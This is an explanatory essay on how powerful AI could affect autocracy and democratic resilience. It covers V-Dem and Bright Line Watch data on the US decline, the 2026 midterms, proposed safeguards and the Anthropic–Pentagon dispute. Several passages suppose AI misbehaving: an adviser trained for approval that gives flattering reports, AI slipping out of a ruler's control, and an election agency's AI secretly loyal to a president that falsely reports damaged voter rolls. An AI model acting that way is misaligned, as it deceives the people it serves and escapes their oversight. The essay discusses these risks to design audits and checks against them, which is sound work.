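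A ruler might also get bad advice. If developers train an AI adviser to win the ruler's approval, it may learn to give pleasing reports instead of accurate ones. The ruler might then call an unwinnable election or start a disastrous war. Human advisers have the same incentive, and AI could sometimes do better. The Chinese government often leaves complaints about local corruption online to see how its officials are performing. But a ruler needs reliable information to check an adviser's reports, and that is hard to get when people are afraid to speak.

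The greatest danger to the ruler may be losing control of the AI. Officials usually defect at different times and for different reasons, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system could fail together if they shared a flaw. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that authoritarian governments are as vulnerable as democracies to AI agents that control their own money and computing resources across decentralised networks, where no government can easily hold them to account. However, an autocrat can shut down a data centre without first deciding whether the AI inside it has broken the law. Veitch's argument is therefore stronger for AI that has spread beyond the ruler's territory or that the government can no longer function without.

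The Chinese authorities have acknowledged this danger. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 names AI becoming uncontrollable as a risk.

A ruler who worries that the AI might stop obeying could keep people in charge of the data centres, with the authority to switch it off. Those people could threaten to shut down the government, so the ruler would have to keep them loyal. Giving the AI control of its own off switch would remove that threat, but the ruler would have no protection if the AI stopped obeying.

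## How well democracies withstand pressure: the record and the recent US case

If AI makes autocracies last longer, it matters more whether a democracy can avoid becoming one. In any year, nearly all democracies avoid a serious decline. Most of those that begin to decline break down, although many have later recovered. US democracy has been in decline since 2024, and the president's party lost control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections.

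### How researchers measure resilience

Boese and colleagues count every year from 1900 to 2019 in which a country was a democracy and not already declining. A decline began in 96 of these 4,374 country-years, or 2.2%. Democracy survived 19 (23%) of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019 and broke down in the rest.

These counts depend on the rules for when a decline ends and when a democracy has broken down. A decline ends if V-Dem's electoral democracy index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without a fall of at least 0.01. A democracy has broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, holds an election as an electoral autocracy, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years.

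A small yearly risk adds up, and it has grown since the Cold War.

| | 1900–1992 | 1993–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years at risk | 2,186 | 2,188 |
| Declines that began | 37 | 59 |
| Yearly risk of a decline | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Chance of at least one decline in 20 years | 29% | 42% |
| Completed declines that democracy survived | 8 of 37 | 11 of 47 |

The 20-year figures assume that every democracy faces the same risk, which is not true. Young democracies face much more than old ones.

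V-Dem's *U-turns*, a later count that covers the years to 2023, finds that only nine declines (11%) stopped before democracy broke down. With so few survivors, modest changes in the data or the counting rules can halve the survival rate. In both counts, most declining democracies broke down.

### What correlates with survival

Boese and colleagues measure the strength of courts by whether judges are independent and whether the executive obeys them. Democracies with even moderately strong courts had a low risk of decline. Once a decline had begun, democracies with weak or middling courts were much more likely to break down. The strength of the legislature made no clear difference to either risk, possibly because leaders who dismantle checks by passing laws usually control the legislature already.

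Among countries with little experience of democracy, Boese and colleagues judged Tunisia and Nepal to be at considerable risk in an article published in April 2021. Later that year, Tunisia's president, Kais Saïed, seized power in a self-coup. Income was less strongly linked to avoiding decline than courts or democratic experience were, and recent economic growth was not linked to it at all. Democratic neighbours seemed to help only after a decline had begun.

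By these measures the United States should have been among the safest democracies. It is rich, its democratic institutions are old and its courts were strong. Yet V-Dem's data show a decline starting in 2016, a partial recovery under Joe Biden and another decline from 2024. One risk factor in the statistical results did apply to the United States, since democracies with an earlier decline were much more likely to have another.

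Evidence about parties and civil society comes mostly from comparing cases. In most democracies that survived a decline, voters removed the leader responsible, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. V-Dem finds that broad opposition coalitions helped, especially if they formed early, while a divided opposition helped the leader. Independent election authorities and honest voting contributed to almost half of the recoveries since 2000. Large, sustained protests have often worked too, but have sometimes led to more repression. Attempts to remove the leader by irregular means were the most likely to end in democratic breakdown. Many of these lessons come from successful cases, so it is hard to know how often the same tactics failed.

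### Recovery after a breakdown

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies "democratic turnarounds", in which a decline in democracy leads closely and directly to a recovery. The most common kind, the U-turn, returns a country to roughly its previous level of democracy. By V-Dem's count, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown and then a U-turn.

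Most of these recoveries came quickly, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years. Hungary, which Orbán governed for 16 years, will be a test of that pattern.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, consider this record much less encouraging. They note that more than half of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. This doesn't affect the 46% figure, which covers only declines that began in democracies. But they also find that recent recoveries have been brief. Before 1994, most countries that returned to democracy kept their regained level for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped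 being democracies in the sixth year. The test is strict, because a country can slip below its regained level and still be a democracy.

Democratic recoveries often fail because the old government's laws and appointees remain. In Poland, judges and a president allied with the former ruling party blocked reforms after the party lost the 2023 election. A new government can wait for these appointees' and officials' terms to end, which may take years, or it can break the rules to remove them, which weakens the rule of law it promised to restore. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, was a political prisoner under his predecessor, but his own government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. Nord and colleagues classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy again in 2025.

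### What V-Dem's index shows about the world

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal part covers courts, the legislature, civil liberties and equality before the law. The formula adjusts the electoral score, then gives each part a weight of one quarter and the product of the two a weight of one half. A country with a perfect score on one part and zero on the other would get only 0.25, so good elections cannot make up for a complete lack of other checks.

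By the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. The size of the global decline depends on how one weights countries. If they all count equally, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995, 10% below its peak. Weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level and 30% below its peak, because populous countries such as India have declined. The fall is larger still when countries are weighted by the size of their economies.

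Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise this presentation in a commentary printed in the same report. They trust the data but think the report overstates the global decline, partly because it emphasises averages that a few large countries can dominate. Between 2024 and 2025, the average country's score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They consider the United States the big story of the year.

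### The American decline in 2025

V-Dem's score for the US fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop of 24%, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st. The US has had no larger one-year fall in V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789. Nord and colleagues calculate that a comparable decline took about four years in Hungary, eight in Serbia and ten in Turkey and India.

| Component | Before the decline (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
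|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | Not re-scored | Not re-scored |

The report's measure of legislative constraints fell by 29%. Experts' rating of Congress's oversight of the executive dropped from 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, meaning they thought Congress was unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the government. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. The administration also dismissed the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, of at least 17 agencies, and cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved.

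The courts lost much less of their strength than Congress did. This is moderately reassuring because courts are the check most clearly linked to democratic survival.

The stable election scores are weaker evidence. V-Dem's experts assess most aspects of elections only in years when a country votes, so the 2025 scores describe the 2024 election. They could not reflect later events, such as the Justice Department's lawsuits against 24 states that refused to hand over voter records. The 2026 scores will be the first to cover an election under Trump's second administration.

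### More frequent expert ratings

Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has asked colleagues at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest in the series. By July 2026 the average had recovered to 60, about the same as its lowest point in Trump's first term.

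Surveys taken every few months show that most of the fall in US ratings came in the first months of Trump's second term, after which ratings stabilised and then partly recovered. V-Dem's yearly scores are too infrequent to show this. At 60, the US rating is still low. The same experts recently gave Britain 83, Canada 88, Poland 63 and Mexico 60. They gave 93 to a description of an imaginary strong democracy and 47 to an imaginary illiberal one, where elections are not fully competitive and courts seldom overrule the government.

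The experts disagree about what kind of regime the United States now has. In July, 55% said it had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41% said it had unfair elections with weak checks. They also expect its future to depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. On average, they predict a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it.

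### Are the experts biased?

Bright Line Watch's results cannot fully confirm V-Dem's, because both depend on experts' judgment. If experts have become more pessimistic, both could overstate the decline. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility about global trends. They found much less decline in measures that need little interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. V-Dem researchers replied that they saw little sign of growing pessimism among their experts, and that such measures can miss subtler attacks on courts and the press.

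American political scientists also lean towards the Democrats, so partisanship might affect their ratings of a Republican president. Some of Bright Line Watch's findings count against this explanation. Experts' ratings rose by seven points while Trump was still in office, and in July they were ten points higher than those of Democratic voters. Experts also changed their answers when events warranted it. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) found that the share who thought courts effectively limited the executive rose from 18% to 32% between September 2025 and early 2026, a period in which the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs.

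Other findings suggest that experts can be too gloomy or too easily swayed. Bright Line Watch adjusts experts' forecasts because past ones were too pessimistic. In January 2026, the experts' average rating of US democracy dropped from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, even though they considered the raid a smaller threat to democracy than many other recent events. A change of a few points in one survey therefore means little, but a 14-point fall that has only half reversed is harder to dismiss.

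### The case against the diagnosis

The administration's defenders dispute which changes count as losses for democracy. Many hold the unitary executive theory that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. On this view, independent agencies are the undemocratic part of the government, because voters cannot remove the people who run them. The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which struck down protections against removal for the heads of such agencies. At least three in four of Bright Line Watch's experts consider the decision a threat to democracy.

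Trump replaced a 1960s anti-discrimination order with a ban on diversity programmes at federal contractors. Nord and colleagues treat this as an attack on civil rights, while the administration says it is ending racial discrimination. After the Supreme Court rejected his tariffs, Trump imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. The V-Dem report says this in effect circumvented the court, but a defender could reply that Trump obeyed the ruling and used another power Congress had granted.

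This defence is most convincing on who should run federal agencies. It does much less to justify disobeying court orders or telling the attorney general to prosecute the president's opponents, since control of the executive branch does not put a president above the courts. Showing that a change was legal does not help the defence much either, because Erdoğan's changes to the Turkish courts were also mostly legal.

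Republican voters rated American democracy more highly than Democrats did in July, by 59 to 50, but 32% of each party's supporters said the country had unfair elections and weak checks. Republicans and Democrats often had different problems in mind. Only 25% of Republicans believed that elections were free of pervasive fraud and manipulation, compared with 81% of experts. The Republican share had fallen from 50% in February 2025, while Trump continued to make unsupported claims of fraud.

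### The November 2026 midterms

Before the midterms, there were serious doubts about their fairness. Trump had mused in January that "we shouldn't even have an election", and in the autumn he refused to rule out sending immigration officers to polling places, according to IBTimes UK's *'Absolutely Willing'* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned about a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote, since about half of registered voters lacked a valid passport in their current name. Several states had also redrawn their congressional districts to favour one party. Even so, 82% of Bright Line Watch's experts were confident in July that officials across the country would count the votes properly.

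On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, including seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. They also won at least three House districts in Florida that Republican legislators had redrawn to keep them from winning. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) describes the new Democratic majorities as the largest in decades.

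That night Trump told The New York Times he would accept the results and work with the Democrats, as The Straits Times' *Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections* (2026) reported. He blamed the defeat on his absence from the ballot. He later posted a picture of a campaign hat with the word "VETO" on it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump deflects blame for midterms rout but says accepts results* (2026).

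The result is strong evidence that the opposition could still campaign, win and have its victory recognised. It also counts against the bleakest view of the country, that voters can no longer remove those in power. But it does not prove that the elections were fair in every respect. Hungary's opposition won under rules that Orbán had written because its lead was large enough to overcome them. Redrawn districts matter most in close votes, and this vote was not close.

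Trump also had less to lose by accepting the result than he would have in a presidential election, because his own office was not at stake. In 2020, when it was, he pressed officials to change the result and his supporters stormed the Capitol. The 2028 election will be a harder test because control of the executive branch will be at stake, even if Trump is not a candidate.

### Checks that the election did not settle

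When the new Congress meets in January 2027, committees in both chambers will be able to investigate the administration, and the Senate will be able to reject Trump's nominees for the courts and the cabinet. These powers address the weakness that V-Dem's experts scored most harshly. If the experts see Congress using them, Congress's scores should recover, but not before the figures for 2027.

Passing laws will be much harder. NPR notes that Trump keeps his veto, so most bills will need his support. Congress also relies on the executive to spend money as the law directs and to answer its demands for evidence. If the administration ignored those demands, the dispute would probably go to the courts and could take many months. IBTimes UK reported that Trump said on the eve of the election that he would pardon staff and allies in advance if he needed to protect them. Such pardons would weaken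 some investigations by reducing the threat of prosecution.

The election also did not undo the changes inside the government. More than 300,000 federal employees were dismissed or chose to leave in 2025, and about 70% of the lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division left. A new majority in Congress cannot quickly replace their experience, and it does not change who gives orders to the employees who remain.

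The timing is favourable because past recoveries often began with an election, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle after the decline started. But in Brazil and Poland, voters replaced the governing leader or party, while Trump remains in office until January 2029. By Boese and colleagues' rules, the American decline would end if the electoral index rose from 0.74 to 0.77 in a single year. The midterms make such a rise more likely, but attacks on the press could still outweigh their effect.

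### Predicting resilience to powerful AI

V-Dem's principal investigators caution against projecting current trends forward, because their data cover only the past. The patterns were changing even before AI could have had much effect. The yearly risk of democratic decline rose by more than half after 1992, and recoveries, which had once lasted, became brief.

Powerful AI could also change why some democracies survive. Strong courts and long experience of democracy probably help partly because officials carry out rulings and object when a leader breaks the rules. AI systems that replaced those officials would preserve this protection only if they had similar limits built in. Two countries with the same score for their courts might face very different risks, depending on whose orders their AI systems followed.

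A leader with an AI workforce might also get much more done between elections. Successful recoveries have typically taken four to six years, long enough for voters to have another chance to remove the government. In the United States, experts' ratings of democracy reached their low point in April 2025, 19 months before the next national election.

AI could also help those defending democracy, for example by letting a small congressional staff search millions of government records for evidence of wrongdoing. Past data cannot show which side would gain more. They are a better guide to the next few years, while people still do most of a government's work, than to a time when AI does. For that later period, the democracies that failed may be more informative than those that survived. A democracy that broke down even though its leader needed thousands of willing helpers would probably have been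 no safer if the leader had needed fewer. But if a democracy survived because people refused to help, it might not survive once AI could do their work.

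## Laws and institutions that could protect democracies

Officials and soldiers can delay, expose or stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out. If AI took over their work, laws and institutions would have to provide this check instead. Most of the safeguards in this section come from Davidson and colleagues, who accept that a determined leader could remove many of them. They still expect the safeguards to help, because other powerful people would resist attempts to remove them and because some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy.

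In a hypothetical democracy, the election agency once employed 2,000 people, but AI now does nearly all the work and only 40 staff remain. The law fixes the date of each election but lets the agency postpone one after a natural disaster. The president expects to lose the next election and, eight weeks before it, orders the agency's AI to postpone it by six months, citing a cyberattack on the voter rolls.

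### AI that follows the law

The broadest safeguard is to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. This would make it harder for a leader to use an AI workforce to dismantle checks on their power or stage a coup. A company can put the rule in its model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave and guides their training. A government can require it through contracts or through legislation, which takes longer to pass but is harder to reverse.

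The rule works best against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to discard ballots. Here, the president claims to be using an emergency power. Davidson and colleagues see problems with each way of handling an unclear law. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people may have had intentions that nobody else knew about. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could use it to seize power. If it relies on its own reading of the law, someone may find a loophole. Their firmest advice is to test models in advance on a huge number of unusual cases.

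To avoid much of the problem with elections, the agency's AI could by default keep preparing for the original date until a court approved a new one. This would waste some money if the cyberattack was real, but the election could still go ahead if the attack was an excuse to delay it.

Companies already publish model specs, but governments may not accept the limits in them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. That standard would not protect the election if the president's lawyers decided what was lawful. The president could also replace the agency's AI with a more obedient model.

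### Audits and multiple suppliers

Even without an order, the agency's AI could falsely report that the voter rolls were damaged and recommend a delay if it were secretly loyal to the president. Independent audits could catch this hidden loyalty before the agency began to use the system.

Auditors need extensive access to do this. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors access to the model's internal workings, the code behind its training and a record of changes to that code. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of the finished model to detect any later tampering, though each legitimate update would need a new check.

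The United States does not yet require such audits. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require outside audits of the largest frontier developers twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and company leaders signed a voluntary safety accord with Donald Trump.

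Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A system that served a president and a few advisers would be exempt. A president could also appoint friendly auditors or classify a system to keep outsiders from examining it. An audit for hidden loyalties also offers no protection if the AI openly obeys the president.

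Buying AI from several companies limits the damage if auditors miss a secret loyalty in one company's AI. One company's AI could run the election agency while another's checked the agency's reports and verified that the voter rolls were intact. Davidson and colleagues stress that the suppliers must not all rely on the same underlying AI. Even then, one disloyal supplier's robots might be enough for a coup if the army's other machines did not intervene.

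Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to speed up purchases of models from several companies. A Senate defence bill would also make the Pentagon favour technology from multiple suppliers, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. But buying from several companies offers little protection unless their systems check one another, and a president could still demand that every supplier build obedient systems.

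If the government merged the leading AI companies into one project, no independent supplier would remain at the frontier. Outside auditors would also know far less than the project about how to hide a loyalty in an AI system. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a merger unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If it went ahead, they would want courts and legislative committees to oversee the project, and perhaps the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of its leaders.

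### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the opposition

If the executive alone had the best AI, the president's lawyers could produce a detailed case for delaying the election overnight, while opponents might need weeks to answer it. With equally good AI, the opposition could file a challenge within hours, independent experts could investigate the alleged cyberattack, and the court could review the evidence before election day. Equal access to AI is most useful against an elected leader who is dismantling checks from within.

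Davidson and colleagues would share AI differently depending on what it can do.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise legislators from several parties, auditors, company employees, journalists and trusted foreign governments |
| Hacking and cyberdefence | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public AI safety institutes |
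| Military uses | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Equal access also requires enough compute, or the executive could run far more copies of the same model than a parliament could.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving anyone who faces prosecution or other government action a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. In the United States, this could become part of the right to a lawyer.

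American policy has instead given the executive earlier access to new models. A June order asked companies to let the federal government review them up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The order put only executive agencies in charge of developing the tests. A president could go further and press companies to withhold a model from Congress on security grounds. Congress would be safer with its own data centre and contracts, but a president could still disobey the courts even if the other branches had the best AI.

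### Amodei's line between defence and repression

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that democracies cannot simply give up dangerous uses of AI, because only comparably powerful AI could counter an autocracy's drones, hacking and propaganda. An autocracy that got ahead might also extend its lead by using its AI to build better AI. But tools that need few operators let democratic governments bypass people who might object. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

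Amodei treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people as completely illegitimate. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. Amodei mainly fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee these systems.

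In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) welcomes much of Amodei's essay but notes that Amodei has a financial stake in AI policy. Frazier also thinks the essay doesn't clearly distinguish very powerful AI from ordinary AI. Costly safety rules could favour established companies and so concentrate power, which is one of the dangers Amodei wants to prevent.

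Others question Amodei's motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt its competitors. The article also points to Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and its partnership with Palantir, whose products US immigration agents use to track down migrants. None of this clearly breaks Amodei's rule, but it raises the concern that a government could turn defence tools on people at home.

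Amodei's motives do not settle whether the rule is good. A more serious weakness is that the rule gives little guidance on hard cases. Autocracies and democracies both want effective drones, so asking whether a weapon makes them more alike does not determine how many people should control it.

### Limits on surveillance and propaganda

Limits on surveillance and propaganda would make it harder for a president who delayed an election to find likely protest organisers and to convince everyone else that the delay was routine.

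American law leaves large gaps in protection against government surveillance. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably allow the government to record everything people say in public, which AI could use to infer most citizens' loyalties. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. But agencies can buy personal data from companies, a loophole Amodei wants Congress to close.

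The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the military from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang considers the bill's protections less specific than those in competing bills. The European Union's AI Act already bans most live face recognition by police in public places, but it does not cover national security.

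A rule against propaganda is harder to write, because a government must be able to explain its policies. Davidson and colleagues would forbid government AI from serving partisan interests and let people read the model spec of any AI they talk to. The agency's chatbot could then announce a new date, but it could not have secret instructions to persuade voters to support the president. None of the bills covered in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* deals with propaganda.

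A president can avoid surveillance limits by using exceptions, as Russia's security agencies do, or by withdrawing limits that rest only on presidential policy. Trump's June memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that centred on civil rights and privacy.

Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make laws expire unless legislators renew them, so that legislators have to revisit rules that work badly. These clauses suit government powers better than limits on those powers. For example, Section 702 is a US law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The agencies also collect some Americans' messages this way. The law lapsed on 12 June after Congress deadlocked. The agencies were expected to continue collecting communications until March 2027 under existing approvals, but would then need new authority. If a limit on surveillance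 had lapsed in the same way, the deadlock would have given the agencies more freedom.

### Several people to authorise force

If crowds protested against the delay, the president might order armed robots to clear the streets. Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so a general would need many people's cooperation. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require several people's approval, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

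Requiring several officials to approve an order protects much better against illegal orders if some of the approvals must come from people the president cannot remove, such as judges or legislators. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order. If three must agree and they decide independently, the chance that all of them approve is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a president who could replace anyone who refused would need to try only about five people for each post, or 15 in total. In 1973, two officials refused Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor before a third carried it out.

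American rules don't go that far. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. But all of them belong to the executive, and they approve types of weapon, not each use of force. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the process for an urgent military need. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, but a coup could be over by then.

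Presidents can also change the directive without Congress, and Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. The Senate bill would put the review process into law and require that people be able to intervene and shut weapons down. Small Wars Journal describes the bill as effectively overriding Trump's instruction. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

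The same bill would create a single command for drones because, as a Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026), warfare is changing so fast that the military needs "some measure of centralization". A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force involving autonomous weapons. That would help keep humans in charge of decisions to kill, but it would do little to stop a coup led by the commander.

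Amodei would ban all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by police. The president would then need human soldiers or police to clear the streets, and they could refuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar ban, but would still let military robots fight foreign invaders or other AI systems inside the country. With this exception, loyal robots could resist a plotter's machines.

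Amodei also suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues want any such switch to work even if the AI malfunctions or turns disloyal. But a plotter who gained control of the switch could disable the machines defending the government, so several people would also need to share control of it.

### Keeping citizens' leverage

A country could also keep people in a few positions where their refusal would matter. For example, the law might require three of the election agency's remaining staff to sign any change to an election date, and protect those staff from dismissal. This would make it harder for a leader to remove checks on their power.

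The United States has long protected many officials from political dismissal, but *Trump v. Slaughter* showed that courts can strike down such protections. A president could also leave the posts empty, or dismiss people illegally and let the court case continue past the election. It would be sensible to protect only a few critical posts, because officials who could block everything would also obstruct an elected government.

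Broad ownership of AI wealth, through a public fund like Norway's or individual shares, would also preserve some leverage. Amodei supports taxing AI companies and mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments.

Who controls the shares matters as much as who receives the income. If ministers voted the shares on citizens' behalf, people would get dividends while the executive gained power over AI companies. Individual accounts would avoid this, though a president could try to freeze opponents' accounts. Citizens could use their wealth to pay for lawyers, independent media and a long strike, though it would not directly stop the election delay.

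AI could also help citizens discuss public decisions and watch their officials. For example, it could summarise thousands of comments on how to run an election after a real cyberattack. Whoever ran the system could distort the summary, so people would need access to the original comments and to competing systems.

To help expose illegal orders, Davidson and colleagues suggest AI that alerts independent people if someone asks it to assist a coup. If a president gave such an order to an agency's AI, it could immediately send the order to the courts and every party in the legislature. But officials often resist being watched, as they did with China's Zero Trust system. A president would have more power than those officials to switch off the alerts, so the law would need to make doing so grounds for an immediate investigation.

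### Oversight that a president could abuse

Governments need power over AI companies to inspect their models for hidden loyalties or stop a dangerous release. A president could use the same power to make companies remove the safeguards. In the election example, the president could threaten to block a supplier's next model unless the supplier changed the agency's AI to approve the delay.

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limiting the use of its products for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using the company's products. Davidson and colleagues had argued a year earlier that governments could not change an AI supplier's terms of service on their own, but the dispute showed that a government can still punish a supplier for refusing to change them. In a party-line vote, the House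 rejected a proposal to ban such retaliation, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

In June, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

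Amodei still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but his proposal would limit this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. Outside testers would assess the models, and the law would guard against political favouritism. These limits would make abuse easier to recognise but would not rule it out. For example, a president could describe an AI that refused an illegal order as out of control.

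An independent regulator would protect better, but *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it harder to create one that an American president cannot control. Congress could set up its own audit office, though that office could probably only investigate and report, not block a model. Leaving companies without oversight would also be risky, because their leaders could build hidden loyalties into their models with little fear of discovery.

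One compromise would let many bodies inspect models but make it difficult for any one of them to block a release. In an emergency, for example, regulators could block a release for two weeks, after which it could go ahead unless a court extended the ban. The president could still cause a short delay, but could not use an indefinite ban to force a company to help.

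## AI companies and AI models as a check on governments

AI companies can restrain a government in two ways that rifle makers could not. A company can prohibit certain uses of its model by contract, and it can train the model to refuse particular orders. The contractual ban works only if somebody discovers a breach and a court enforces the terms, whereas a refusal takes effect as soon as the order arrives, even if no outsider hears of it.

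In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought over such limits in public and in court.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The defence department worked under these terms for two years and gave Anthropic top-secret clearance.

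In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The surveillance limit therefore mattered most where such surveillance was legal.

The government held that the president and his appointees decide how the military uses its tools, as long as the use is lawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. An officer could hardly do that in the middle of an operation. Axios' *Government doubles down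 on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer also told the court Anthropic might later invent new red lines.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

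The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The department could keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. In early March it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

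### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
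| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation and the wider boycott are unlawful | The department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

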